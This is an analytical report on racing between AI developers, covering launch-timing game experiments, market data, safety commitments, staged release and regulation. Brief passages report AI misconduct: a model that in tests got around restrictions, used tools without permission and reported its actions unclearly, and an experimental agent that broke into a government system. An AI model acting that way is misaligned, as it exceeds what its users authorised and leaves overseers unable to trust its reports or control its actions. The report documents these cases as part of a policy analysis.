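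The difference between 64 and 56 percent is weak evidence that risk matters. Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in that version, compared with 23 percent when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 43 percent when it was 90 percent. The differences between the versions are no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

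The most interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. After choosing Safe, a player had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This could mean that people copy unsafe rivals, or that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a second analysis that gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking, the figure drops to 1.3 and the evidence for any effect is borderline.

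The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe, each extra step of lead raised the odds of choosing it again by about a fifth. So a careful player may start taking risks after falling behind, but a player who got ahead by taking risks tends to keep taking them.

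These results fit poorly with models in which developers respond precisely to payoffs. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that Han's type of model, in which players copy strategies that earn more, predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the human data only by making imitation very weak. With their best-fitting settings, a player would switch to a strategy that earned 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if payoffs had no effect.

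For AI policy, the experiment gives some reason to think that seeing a rival hold back matters more than raising an already large penalty further. But the players risked only their own winnings, and a setback never hurt the loser, so the experiment doesn't test Tan's claim about disasters that hit everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play this game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

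GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but played differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do, and the level of risk best predicted what two of the Gemini models would do.

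In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Risk-taking also did not rise steadily with the number of players. A researcher using language models to test whether trailing players take more risks, or whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, could therefore get different answers by changing a sentence in the prompt.

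A model can also make valid moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about the state of the race after a move and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs. Larger models probably do much better, and five of the seven models in the race were also small and cheap. Still, the models differ too much from one another to be good substitutes for company heads in research on launch timing.

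### Do launches take customers from rivals?

Whether developers face the kind of race the students faced depends on how much one company's launch hurts the others. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) studied seven AI assistants using mobile app store data from May 2023 to December 2025. It compared the 30 days before each of 15 major launches with the 30 days after. The total number of daily users rose every time, by 13.7 percent on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, for example, ChatGPT gained users too. ChatGPT's market share fell from 89 to 79 percent over the whole period, but its daily users more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million.

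If a launch took nothing from rivals, there would be no race. In the earlier example of two developers with older models on sale, suppose each earns 10 a month with its old model and 18 with its new one, whatever the other does. Each would release after two months, and neither would gain by going first.

A company can gain users after a rival's launch and still have fewer than it would have had otherwise, so the app data don't establish whether the launch helped or hurt it. If ChatGPT had kept 89 percent of the market, it would have had about 50 million more daily users in December 2025. A person who opens two assistants on the same day is probably counted twice, so the total can grow without any new people. This may help explain why total downloads rose after only half of the launches.

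If the market was already growing before a launch, comparing the weeks before and after can also overstate the launch's effect. The market grew by 19.1 percent around OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025, but ChatGPT had already been adding 1.2 million daily users a day in the first quarter, with a peak of 5 million a day in late March. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes and that the weeks they compare overlap when launches are close together. In the more cautious abstract of the journal version, *Three Winning AI Strategies*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues write that launches reward the launcher "without measurably harming rivals". With only 15 launches, many of them overlapping, even moderate harm would be hard to measure.

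The study is also ambiguous about the first-mover share. ChatGPT came first among the popular assistants and still had 79 percent of mobile users three years later, which suggests a large and lasting advantage. But developers deciding when to release their next model need to know the gain from being first with each new generation, which looks much smaller. Google's three launches together added less than three percentage points to Gemini's share.

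In Qi's model, even a small gain would cause a race if it were permanent. With a first-mover share of only 0.51, the first release would come at time 1.67 instead of 2.40. How long a gain lasts therefore matters as much as its size, and a 30-day comparison can't show whether a gain lasts beyond those 30 days.

The data also leave out business contracts and sales to software developers. Claude had only about 0.5 percent of mobile users, but much of Anthropic's revenue seems to come from businesses, which may find it harder to switch. In its announcement of the study, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), the Robert H. Smith School of Business warns that the companies may not coexist so easily once the market grows more slowly. A company could then gain many ordinary users only by taking them from others.

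### Why launches come in clusters

Four large American companies released models within three days in the first week of September 2026, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, and that updates had come faster partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays.

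OpenAI cannot have built Astra in reply to Anthropic. According to 字母榜's *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* (2026), the company trained it on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas and designed everything from the network to the model for that scale. Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. By Wednesday, Reece already expected the launch the next day (*Astra*, blog post, 2026). Anthropic's launch could have moved Astra's date by a few days at most. It is just as possible that Anthropic launched first because it knew Astra was coming.

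Google's release that week suggests that companies respond to rivals with whatever they have ready. TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* reported that Google released a model from its cheaper Flash range while users were still waiting for a new flagship.

Some launches would cluster even if developers ignored each other's timing. Suppose eight developers each launch a model every 60 days on average, on random dates. The chance of four or more launches in any given week is about 1.5 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 55 percent.

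The average time between launches is also easy to misread, because it can fall without any developer speeding up. If four developers each launch every 90 days, a new model comes out about every 22 days. If four more developers join at the same pace, the gap falls to about 11 days. The average also depends on whether cheaper versions and small upgrades count as launches.

Repeated launches close together by the same two companies are a better sign that companies watch each other. Anthropic released models on 1, 22 and 28 September 2026, and OpenAI on 3, 22 and 29 September. The newsletter issue *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes the later launches as a race to release smarter and cheaper models. If OpenAI had picked three of the month's 22 weekdays at random, the chance of one launch falling on the same day as each Anthropic launch or within the next two weekdays would have been less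 than 2 percent.

That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who looks through enough launch dates will find a striking pattern. Shared causes could also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI held its annual developer conference on 29 September, according to 虎嗅网's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026), a Chinese review of the week's AI news. Companies set the dates of such events well in advance, so if either launch in the last pair was a response to the other company's plans, it was probably Anthropic's.

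OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is clearer evidence that developers respond to rivals' launches. After Google released Gemini 3 in November, Altman told staff to put other projects aside and concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. This shows that a rival's launch can change a company's priorities within days. But OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.2 long before then, so the code red can only have affected the last stage of development.

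Even if developers time their launches to match each other, the clusters aren't evidence of a harmful race, because moving a launch by two days takes away almost no time for improvement or testing. In Qi's model, competition does harm because it brings the first launch forward by most of the development period. To find out whether that happens in practice, researchers need to know how much work a company gave up to launch sooner.

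### Shorter tests and a postponed launch

Some evidence of lost testing time comes from people inside the industry. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Both accounts could be true. A shorter test may be no worse if more of it is automated, but automation doesn't help much with dangers that testers find only by using a model for weeks.

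One case also suggests that a company will wait. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its new flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had planned to release it in October. According to 虎嗅网, Astra was much better at complex reasoning but fell short on two safety measures: staying within the limits of what users had authorised, and telling them clearly what it had done. In some tests it tried to get around restrictions and use tools without permission.

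This delay shows that a bad test result can stop a launch in the middle of a race, but not that competition leaves enough time for testing. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm never launches a system that has failed a test, however strong the competition. Competition does harm earlier, by leading firms to launch before the tests are complete. If a company had found nothing wrong and still kept testing while a rival launched, that would be evidence against the model's account.

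OpenAI also lost relatively little by waiting, because it released GPT-6.1 Sol instead, at a fifth of Astra's price. A company with no substitute would have lost more. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful, because an agent that exceeded its permissions could damage the large businesses that buy its models. That same month, the company had admitted that one of its experimental agents had broken into an Australian government system in June. The delay fits the theory that firms are careful when they expect a failure to harm them. It gives less reason to expect such care when the harm would fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

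Public cases also give a biased picture of how often companies wait. A company can gain credit by announcing that it postponed a launch for safety, but it has no reason to announce that it cut a test short. When a company such as Google goes months without a new flagship model, outsiders can't tell whether it is being careful or is behind.

### How researchers could measure strategic timing

Film studios pose a similar puzzle, because they release many of their biggest films on the same holiday weekends. This might be because more people go to the cinema then, or because each studio is reacting to the others. To separate the two explanations, the economist Liran Einav first estimated how many people would go to the cinema in each week of the year if the choice of films were always the same. In *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (2010), Einav then modelled how studios choose release dates as a game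 between them. The results suggested that studios crowded too many films into the holidays, and that moving some of them by a week or two would have increased ticket sales.

For AI, the equivalent of a holiday weekend for film releases might be the end of summer, a conference or the arrival of new chips. But researchers have far fewer AI launches to study, and they lack weekly sales figures for each model, especially for sales to businesses. They also don't know when a model was ready. Film studios usually announce release dates months ahead, so outsiders can see when a date changes, whereas AI developers often announce a launch on the day it happens.

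The most useful records would be when each developer finished training a model, when it had planned to launch, and when it learned of a rival's plans. These dates would help separate the effect of new chips, which would mainly change when a model was finished, from a response to a rival, which would mainly change the time between finishing the model and launching it. If a developer normally spends 40 days on testing and preparation but launches after 25 when a rival surprises it, the 15-day difference would be a direct estimate of the effect of competition. Researchers could then use the company's test records to check whether it had cut safety work or only marketing.

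Companies are unlikely to publish such records, but they could give them in confidence to a regulator or outside evaluator. The records would also reveal cases in which a company finished a model but chose to wait, which public launch dates can't show.

Researchers could estimate the first-mover share separately, using events that take a model off the market for reasons unrelated to a rival's schedule, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026. Records of what its customers bought before, during and after those 18 days would show how many switched to another developer and how many came back. If most returned, a brief period without a rival would be worth little, and the permanent 70 percent share that Qi assumes would be far too high, but if most stayed away, even a short lead could be worth a lot. The result would need careful interpretation, because customers who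 leave when a product disappears may behave differently from those tempted by a newer one.

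## Judging what one developer can do alone: promises to wait and staged access

A developer that wants to avoid a rushed launch could promise to wait. In the preemption example, this promise makes people safer without losing the developer money, but only under conditions that AI developers rarely meet. This contradicts the usual objection, which is that rivals would just launch first and take the developer's customers.

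### One promise between two firms

In Qi's example with a first-mover share m of 0.7, one firm launches at 0.38, the other follows at 2.40, and each earns 0.215. Suppose firm A promises not to release before 2.40, and firm B knows A cannot break the promise.

B no longer has to worry that A will launch first. Its payoff from leading rises until 2.40, so it keeps improving its model and launches just before then, earning almost 0.501. A launches at 2.40, gets 0.3 of the market and earns 0.215, the same as it would have earned in the race.

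A therefore loses nothing by making the promise, which delays the first launch from 0.38 to about 2.40 and raises the quality of the first model from 0.32 to 0.91. Social welfare, by Qi's measure, rises from about 0.06 to 0.702, close to the best attainable value of 0.705. A's promise alone achieves the same welfare that Qi reports for a case in which both firms commit to wait.

However, A gains nothing from its promise, while B gains 0.286, so each firm would prefer the other to make it. A could do better by offering to wait only if B also promises to wait. B would then earn 0.358 if both wait and 0.215 if they race, so it should accept. If A promises unconditionally, B has no such reason to promise, because it earns 0.501 without doing so. The conditional offer carries a risk for the public, because the race goes ahead if B refuses.

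### What breaks the result

With a third firm, if the two followers split what the leader leaves, B and C still race each other, and the first launch comes at 0.17 whether or not A has promised to wait. To delay the first launch, two of the three firms would have to promise to wait. With more firms, all but one would have to.

The result also changes if the leader's market share grows with the length of its lead, as in the formula from Smirnov and Wait's example. If A cannot launch before 2.40, B now wants a long lead as well as a good model. B does best by launching at about 1.42, when it gets 69 percent of the market and earns 0.456, while A earns 0.22.

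With these payoffs, A's promise can even make the first launch earlier. Without the promise, the firms may race, with the first launch at 0.47 and each firm earning 0.22. Or they may both wait until 2.40 and earn 0.358 each, because each knows the other would respond quickly to an early launch. A's promise improves on the race, but it rules out this joint wait because A has given up its ability to respond.

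A promise not to launch *first* avoids this problem. Suppose A binds itself to wait until 2.40 unless B launches earlier. B doesn't have to fear a surprise launch, and it cannot gain a long lead because A would respond. B therefore waits, both launch at 2.40, and each earns 0.358.

A promise to wait does little if A can withdraw it without penalty or warning. B again has to fear a surprise launch, and in Qi's example the first launch time returns to 0.38. A penalty for withdrawing helps if it is large enough. Once the gain from leading rather than following exceeds the penalty, A breaks its promise, so B launches just before that point.

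| Penalty for breaking the promise | First launch | Quality at first launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 0.286 or more | 2.40 | 0.91 |

The penalty needed to secure the full delay is larger than everything A earns by keeping its promise. A notice period could secure the same delay without so large a penalty. If A had to announce that it was withdrawing its promise a month before launching, and B had a model ready, B could launch first and A would gain nothing by withdrawing.

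In later work on voluntary safety commitments, Han and colleagues model developers who choose whether to pledge safe development and are penalised only if they break that pledge. Punishing all risk-taking may suppress development that would have benefited society, and they find that penalising only broken pledges can avoid this. But a firm can escape the penalty by never pledging. This matters little in the two-firm example, where one binding promise is enough, but a great deal with three firms.

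### A promise to finish testing

The two-period safety example is less encouraging. Each firm's system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and a perfect test takes one period. A firm can wait for the result or launch its system untested.

At m = 0.7, the firms may both wait and earn 0.44 each, or both launch early and earn 0.34 each. If A promises to test first and B believes it, B waits too, because it would earn 0.44 by waiting and 0.384 by launching alone. The promise benefits both firms because B no longer fears that A will launch early. B only needs to be 44 percent sure that A will keep its word, although at m = 0.75 it would need to be 80 percent sure.

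At m = 0.8, B launches early even though A has promised to wait, because launching alone earns B 0.456, slightly more than waiting would. A earns 0.224 instead of the 0.34 it would have earned by also launching early. The chance that at least one unsafe system reaches the market early falls from 28 to 20 percent. But if harm grows with the number of users, the expected harm stays the same, because B's untested system serves the whole market.

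The examples differ because B could be first with a finished model in the preemption example, while here it can be first only by skipping its tests. A could remove this difference by also promising to launch after B once both have finished testing. If the later launch order decides market shares in the same way, B would expect to earn

0.72 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.656

by waiting, and it would wait. A would still earn only 0.224, so a firm that cared only about profit would not make this offer.

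### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind, committing "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The promise had no end date and applied regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic replaced the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should take but won't commit to following alone.

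The company's main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. In an interview with TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

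Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. It had expected clear thresholds of dangerous capability, but found that its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge while slower laboratory studies remained inconclusive. By the time such a study was complete, more powerful models were available. It also said that some of the safeguards it had promised might be impossible for one company to provide, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

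Kaplan's argument fits the three-firm example, in which one firm's promise doesn't change when the first launch happens. It would be less convincing if only two developers were close to the frontier. The argument that a firm loses nothing by promising to wait doesn't apply to Anthropic, because firm A in Qi's example keeps improving its model while it waits, whereas Anthropic had promised to stop training as well as to hold back finished models. A developer that stops training falls further behind every month, and in the models of stopping first, it can lose a lot if rivals are slow to confirm that it has stopped.

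The February change is some evidence that voluntary commitments become harder to keep under competition, but not the direct confirmation Qi calls it. Qi published the prediction a month after the change, it is a single case, and the unclear thresholds and unachievable safeguards might have forced a revision even without competitors.

The change probably made later promises harder to believe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model, but that saying so openly was more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later. In the safety example, a loss of trust matters most when the first-mover advantage is large, because a rival may then need to be 80 percent sure that the promise will be kept, and a less trusted promise that could still reassure a rival with a 44 percent threshold may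 not be enough.

A firm promise can also do harm, because a company that commits itself to a badly chosen threshold may pause for no good reason or fail to pause when it should. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is a fair description of precommitment. But the flexibility has a drawback too, since Anthropic commits only to publishing policy changes by the day they take effect, and rivals may get no advance notice.

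Companies can still pause without having promised to. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after an incident involving its own AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki says he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. A pause that wasn't promised can give a company time to fix a problem, but it does less to reduce the pressure to race, because a rival that can't predict the pause has to plan its own launch as if there will be none.

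### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic makes two promises that could delay a launch. Both depend on its competitors and concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

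Anthropic gives up little by promising to wait while it has a lead. A developer that is well ahead can delay at little risk even without a promise, as the faster firm does in the corrected version of Qi's model. The promise may be useful mainly because it makes the company spend the delay on safety. But it lapses when a rival catches up, which is when the pressure to launch first is greatest. It also depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models, so a false rumour that one has caught up could end it.

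Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful, because their precautions can slow Anthropic down too. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so it no longer holds if even one is careless or secretive.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has already built or released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

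Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which leaves out most of the clause's conditions. The clause may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as its Astra model approached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the model's Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

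### When a conditional promise deters a rival

A hypothetical example shows when such a clause discourages haste. Two firms sell models with costly safeguards. A firm that removes its safeguards saves 10, and it also takes 15 in sales from its rival if the rival keeps its own. Each firm that removes its safeguards also raises the risk of a disaster, which adds an expected loss of 8 for each of the two firms.

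If A has promised to keep its safeguards whatever happens, B gains 10 + 15 − 8 = 17 by removing its own. If B knows that A would follow at once, B no longer expects the extra sales, and it faces the risk from both models. It would lose 6:

10 − 8 − 8 = −6

A's threat is credible because, once B has removed its safeguards, A loses 23 by keeping its own and only 6 by removing them too. B therefore keeps its safeguards, and A never has to carry out the threat.

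The threat deters B only if A responds quickly. B gains at a rate of 17 until A follows and loses at a rate of 6 afterwards, so A must follow within about the first 26 percent of the time the models are on sale. For a model that sells for three months, that is a little over three weeks. A company that first has to confirm rigorously what its rival has done might need longer.

For A's clause to deter B, B must also take the danger seriously. If B thinks that each unprotected model adds an expected loss of only 4, it expects to gain 2 even when A follows, so it goes ahead. A's clause then leaves the public with two unprotected models instead of one. A third firm with a similar clause may respond to A or B by releasing its own unprotected model.

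OpenAI's conditions limit this spread, but they also weaken the threat. A developer can use such a clause to deter a careless rival only by threatening to do something it would prefer not to do. In the example, A's response doubles the risk, so a rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk would probably forbid it. B could then remove its safeguards and keep the extra sales.

The limits may also fail when many firms apply them separately. Suppose a careless launch has raised the chance of severe harm to 10 percent, and each of six other developers would add half a percentage point by lowering its safeguards. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 13 percent. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than its rival should keep its safeguards from becoming weaker than the careless firm's. But if two companies with such a rule each underestimated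 the other's safeguards, they could take turns lowering their own, each believing it was still the more careful one.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other developers impose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. This makes it harder to use a rival's behaviour as an excuse, but it also slows any response meant to deter the rival.

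### Letting defenders use a model first

A developer can also release a model in stages, giving selected users access before everyone else. Unlike a promise to wait, this can reduce harm even if rivals don't change their plans. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model staged release for AI systems that can find flaws in software. Such systems help both the people who fix the flaws and the people who exploit them.

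In the game, a lab first commits to a window, the number of weeks for which defenders have the new AI model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero means a public launch. The lab can also withhold the model from everyone. The attacker and defender then compete over one or more software flaws. The lab chooses the window by working out how they will respond to it.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then users take nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. After the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch.

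Landolt and colleagues estimate these chances for five successive models. For example, an attacker using Claude Opus 4.6 has a 14 percent chance per week of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, compared with 26 percent for an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview. Their estimates imply the following average times for a single flaw, excluding attacks based on a shipped patch.

| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
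| --- | --- | --- |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender gets it, the defender is usually ready first.

The full calculation gives similar results. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. With two flaws, the lab's best window is 24 weeks. Compared with a public launch, this cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth and improves the defender's result by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for one week.

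Landolt and colleagues subtract 0.05 from the lab's payoff for each week it holds the model back, so a 24-week window lowers the payoff by 1.2. A lab that counts the defender's losses as its own would still prefer this window to a public launch. If it counted less than about a third of those losses, it would prefer the public launch to a 24-week window, although it might still choose a shorter one. They acknowledge that a lab's preferred window may be too short for society.

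The exact length of the best window means little, because the delay cost is an assumption and the window falls from 24 weeks to 12 with one flaw instead of two. The chances of success come from five invented expert personas, all played by GPT-5.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five real experts. The nine weeks for installing patches are probably too short, because the model treats an average time of 63 days as the time by which everyone has finished. The case for giving defenders some head start is stronger. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, a head start remained the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of trials for each new model.

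### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software vulnerabilities. Landolt and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. They also cite Mozilla, which used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

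Landolt and colleagues read the programme as the kind of head start their model recommends. The move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview improved the attacker's skills more than the defender's, and a head start was the best choice in 95 percent of trials, the highest share of any case. This gives a good reason for Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic reasoned this way. The company might also have wanted time to build safeguards or lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

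Mozilla's result supports the idea that defenders can use early access productively. But nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found, so we can't tell how many attacks the programme prevented. Mozilla can also send browser updates directly to its users, whereas a hospital with old equipment may take much longer to install a patch. The maker of that equipment gets no head start if it isn't one of the selected partners.

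The model has only one lab, which is its most important omission for launch timing. Landolt and colleagues leave competition to future work. If a rival publicly released an equally capable model after eight weeks, attackers would have it from then on, and the remaining 16 weeks of a 24-week window would reduce the lab's payoff by 0.8 without protecting anyone. A lab should therefore expect its window to be useful for no longer than its lead over the next developer willing to launch openly.

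A lab also loses more from the early-access window when it has competitors. Qi models staged release as a choice of how much of the market to serve at first, and finds that a larger first-mover share leads firms to use fewer and shorter stages. How much a lab loses depends on who gets early access. If its partners are also its most valuable customers, it may win their business during the window and lose little by making everyone else wait.

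## Choosing rules and agreements that bind every developer

A lab that waits on its own may lose customers to rivals that don't. A rule that binds every developer removes this problem, and in many of the examples above it would leave the developers themselves better off. To delay the first launch, a rule has to make leading early less attractive relative to following. Some well-known proposals do this, while others leave the comparison unchanged.

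### Minimum quality standards

If a regulator bans the release of any model below a set quality, neither firm has to fear that the other will launch early. In Qi's example with a first-mover share m of 0.7, the best standard is a quality of 0.93, which both firms reach at time 2.64. They launch together and each earn 0.357, compared with 0.215 in the race, and social welfare reaches its highest attainable value, 0.705.

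Qi also states that any weaker standard is better than none if it delays the first launch. That would be true if both firms launched at 0.38 without a standard. But on the consistent reading, in which the second firm waits until 2.40, a weak standard can do harm.

| Minimum quality | First launch | Second launch | Payoffs of the two firms | Social welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.215, 0.215 | 0.06 |
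| 0.45 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.297, 0.215 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.233, 0.233 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.326, 0.326 | 0.54 |
| 0.93 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.357, 0.357 | 0.705 |

With a standard of 0.45, the second firm waits because it prefers 30 percent of the market with a good model to half of it with a poor one. With a standard of 0.50, half of the market at the earliest legal date is worth slightly more to it, so both firms launch at once. Society then gets two mediocre models instead of one poor one and one good one. A standard that makes the firms launch together is better than no rule only if it is above about 0.52.

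These figures assume that the regulator can measure quality and that a better model is always safer. Qi points out that the bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act have repeatedly fallen behind schedule. A quality standard that nobody can define precisely may only delay releases.

In Choi and colleagues' model, the equivalent rule is a compulsory test. In the earlier example with perfect tests and m at 0.8, both firms rush and earn 0.34 each. If the law required both to finish testing before release, each would earn 0.44.

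### Do waiting periods make models worse?

Qi argues that compulsory waiting periods backfire. Suppose a firm must submit its finished model to a regulator, stop improving it, and wait for a fixed time before release. Qi claims that firms would submit their models earlier by the length of the wait, and so launch worse models on the original date.

The claim does not survive a reading of the proof. If a is the date of submission, the payoffs are

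leader = e^(−0.1 × wait) × 0.7 × e^(−0.1a) × (1 − e^(−a))

follower = e^(−0.1 × wait) × 0.215

The wait multiplies both payoffs by the same factor, so they are still equal at a = 0.38. Qi divides out this factor in the proof and gets the original condition, but then states that the submission date moves earlier.

Under Qi's formula, a wait of 0.2 would lead the first firm to submit at 0.18, when quality is 0.16. But submitting then would earn it 0.111, while letting its rival go first would earn it 0.210, so neither firm would submit before 0.38. The wait delays the first release to 0.58, leaves its quality at 0.32 and reduces each firm's payoff by 2 percent.

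Qi expects a waiting period to raise quality if firms may keep improving their models during it. But if the first firm to submit is also the first to release, the leader would submit at 0.18, wait 0.20, and release at 0.38 with the same quality as before. Only a wait longer than 0.38 would delay the release, because a firm can't submit a model before it starts work.

A waiting period could still lead developers to submit earlier if it hurt the follower proportionally more than the leader. For example, if a new generation of models were due on a fixed date, the follower would have fewer months to sell its model, so losing one would take away a larger share of its selling time.

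A wait therefore helps mainly through what reviewers find during it. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. If a 30-day review, like the one Hassabis proposed, caught 60 percent of unsafe systems, the chance that an approved system was unsafe would fall to 9 percent.

China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release since August 2023. Qi offers this requirement as a possible case of the predicted loss of quality, but accepts that whether the loss occurs is an empirical question. The corrected analysis gives no general reason to expect it.

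The United States set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models under an executive order in June 2026. In a coalition letter of 9 September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Confidentiality also matters for launch timing because, if a developer can't tell whether its rivals are submitting their models, the review gives it little assurance that they are waiting too.

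### Taxes, liability and hidden beliefs

A tax on harmful releases can delay the first launch without setting a date. Qi considers a tax equal to the harm a model causes, and that harm falls as the model's quality rises. In the example, a model released at time 0.38 would be worth 0.32 to customers but incur a tax of 0.46, so launching it would lose money. The tax therefore delays the first launch from 0.38 to 0.78, and the quality of the model released rises from 0.32 to 0.54.

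The tax closes about 54 percent of the gap between welfare in the race and the best attainable welfare. It can't close the rest because the first firm to launch still gets 70 percent of the market. Each firm earns 0.213 after tax, almost the same as it would without the tax. This is because the follower's model does little harm and the race still pushes the leader's payoff down to the follower's.

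Liability works like a tax that a firm pays only when something goes wrong. Choi and colleagues calculate the level at which a single firm would make the same decisions as society:

liability = total harm / (1 + consumer benefit per unit of profit)

Suppose a safe system gives consumers 3 for every 1 its developer earns in profit, and an unsafe one causes harm of 20. The developer receives a quarter of the benefit, so the right liability is a quarter of the harm, or 5, the figure used in the earlier safety examples. A developer liable for the full 20 would be too cautious.

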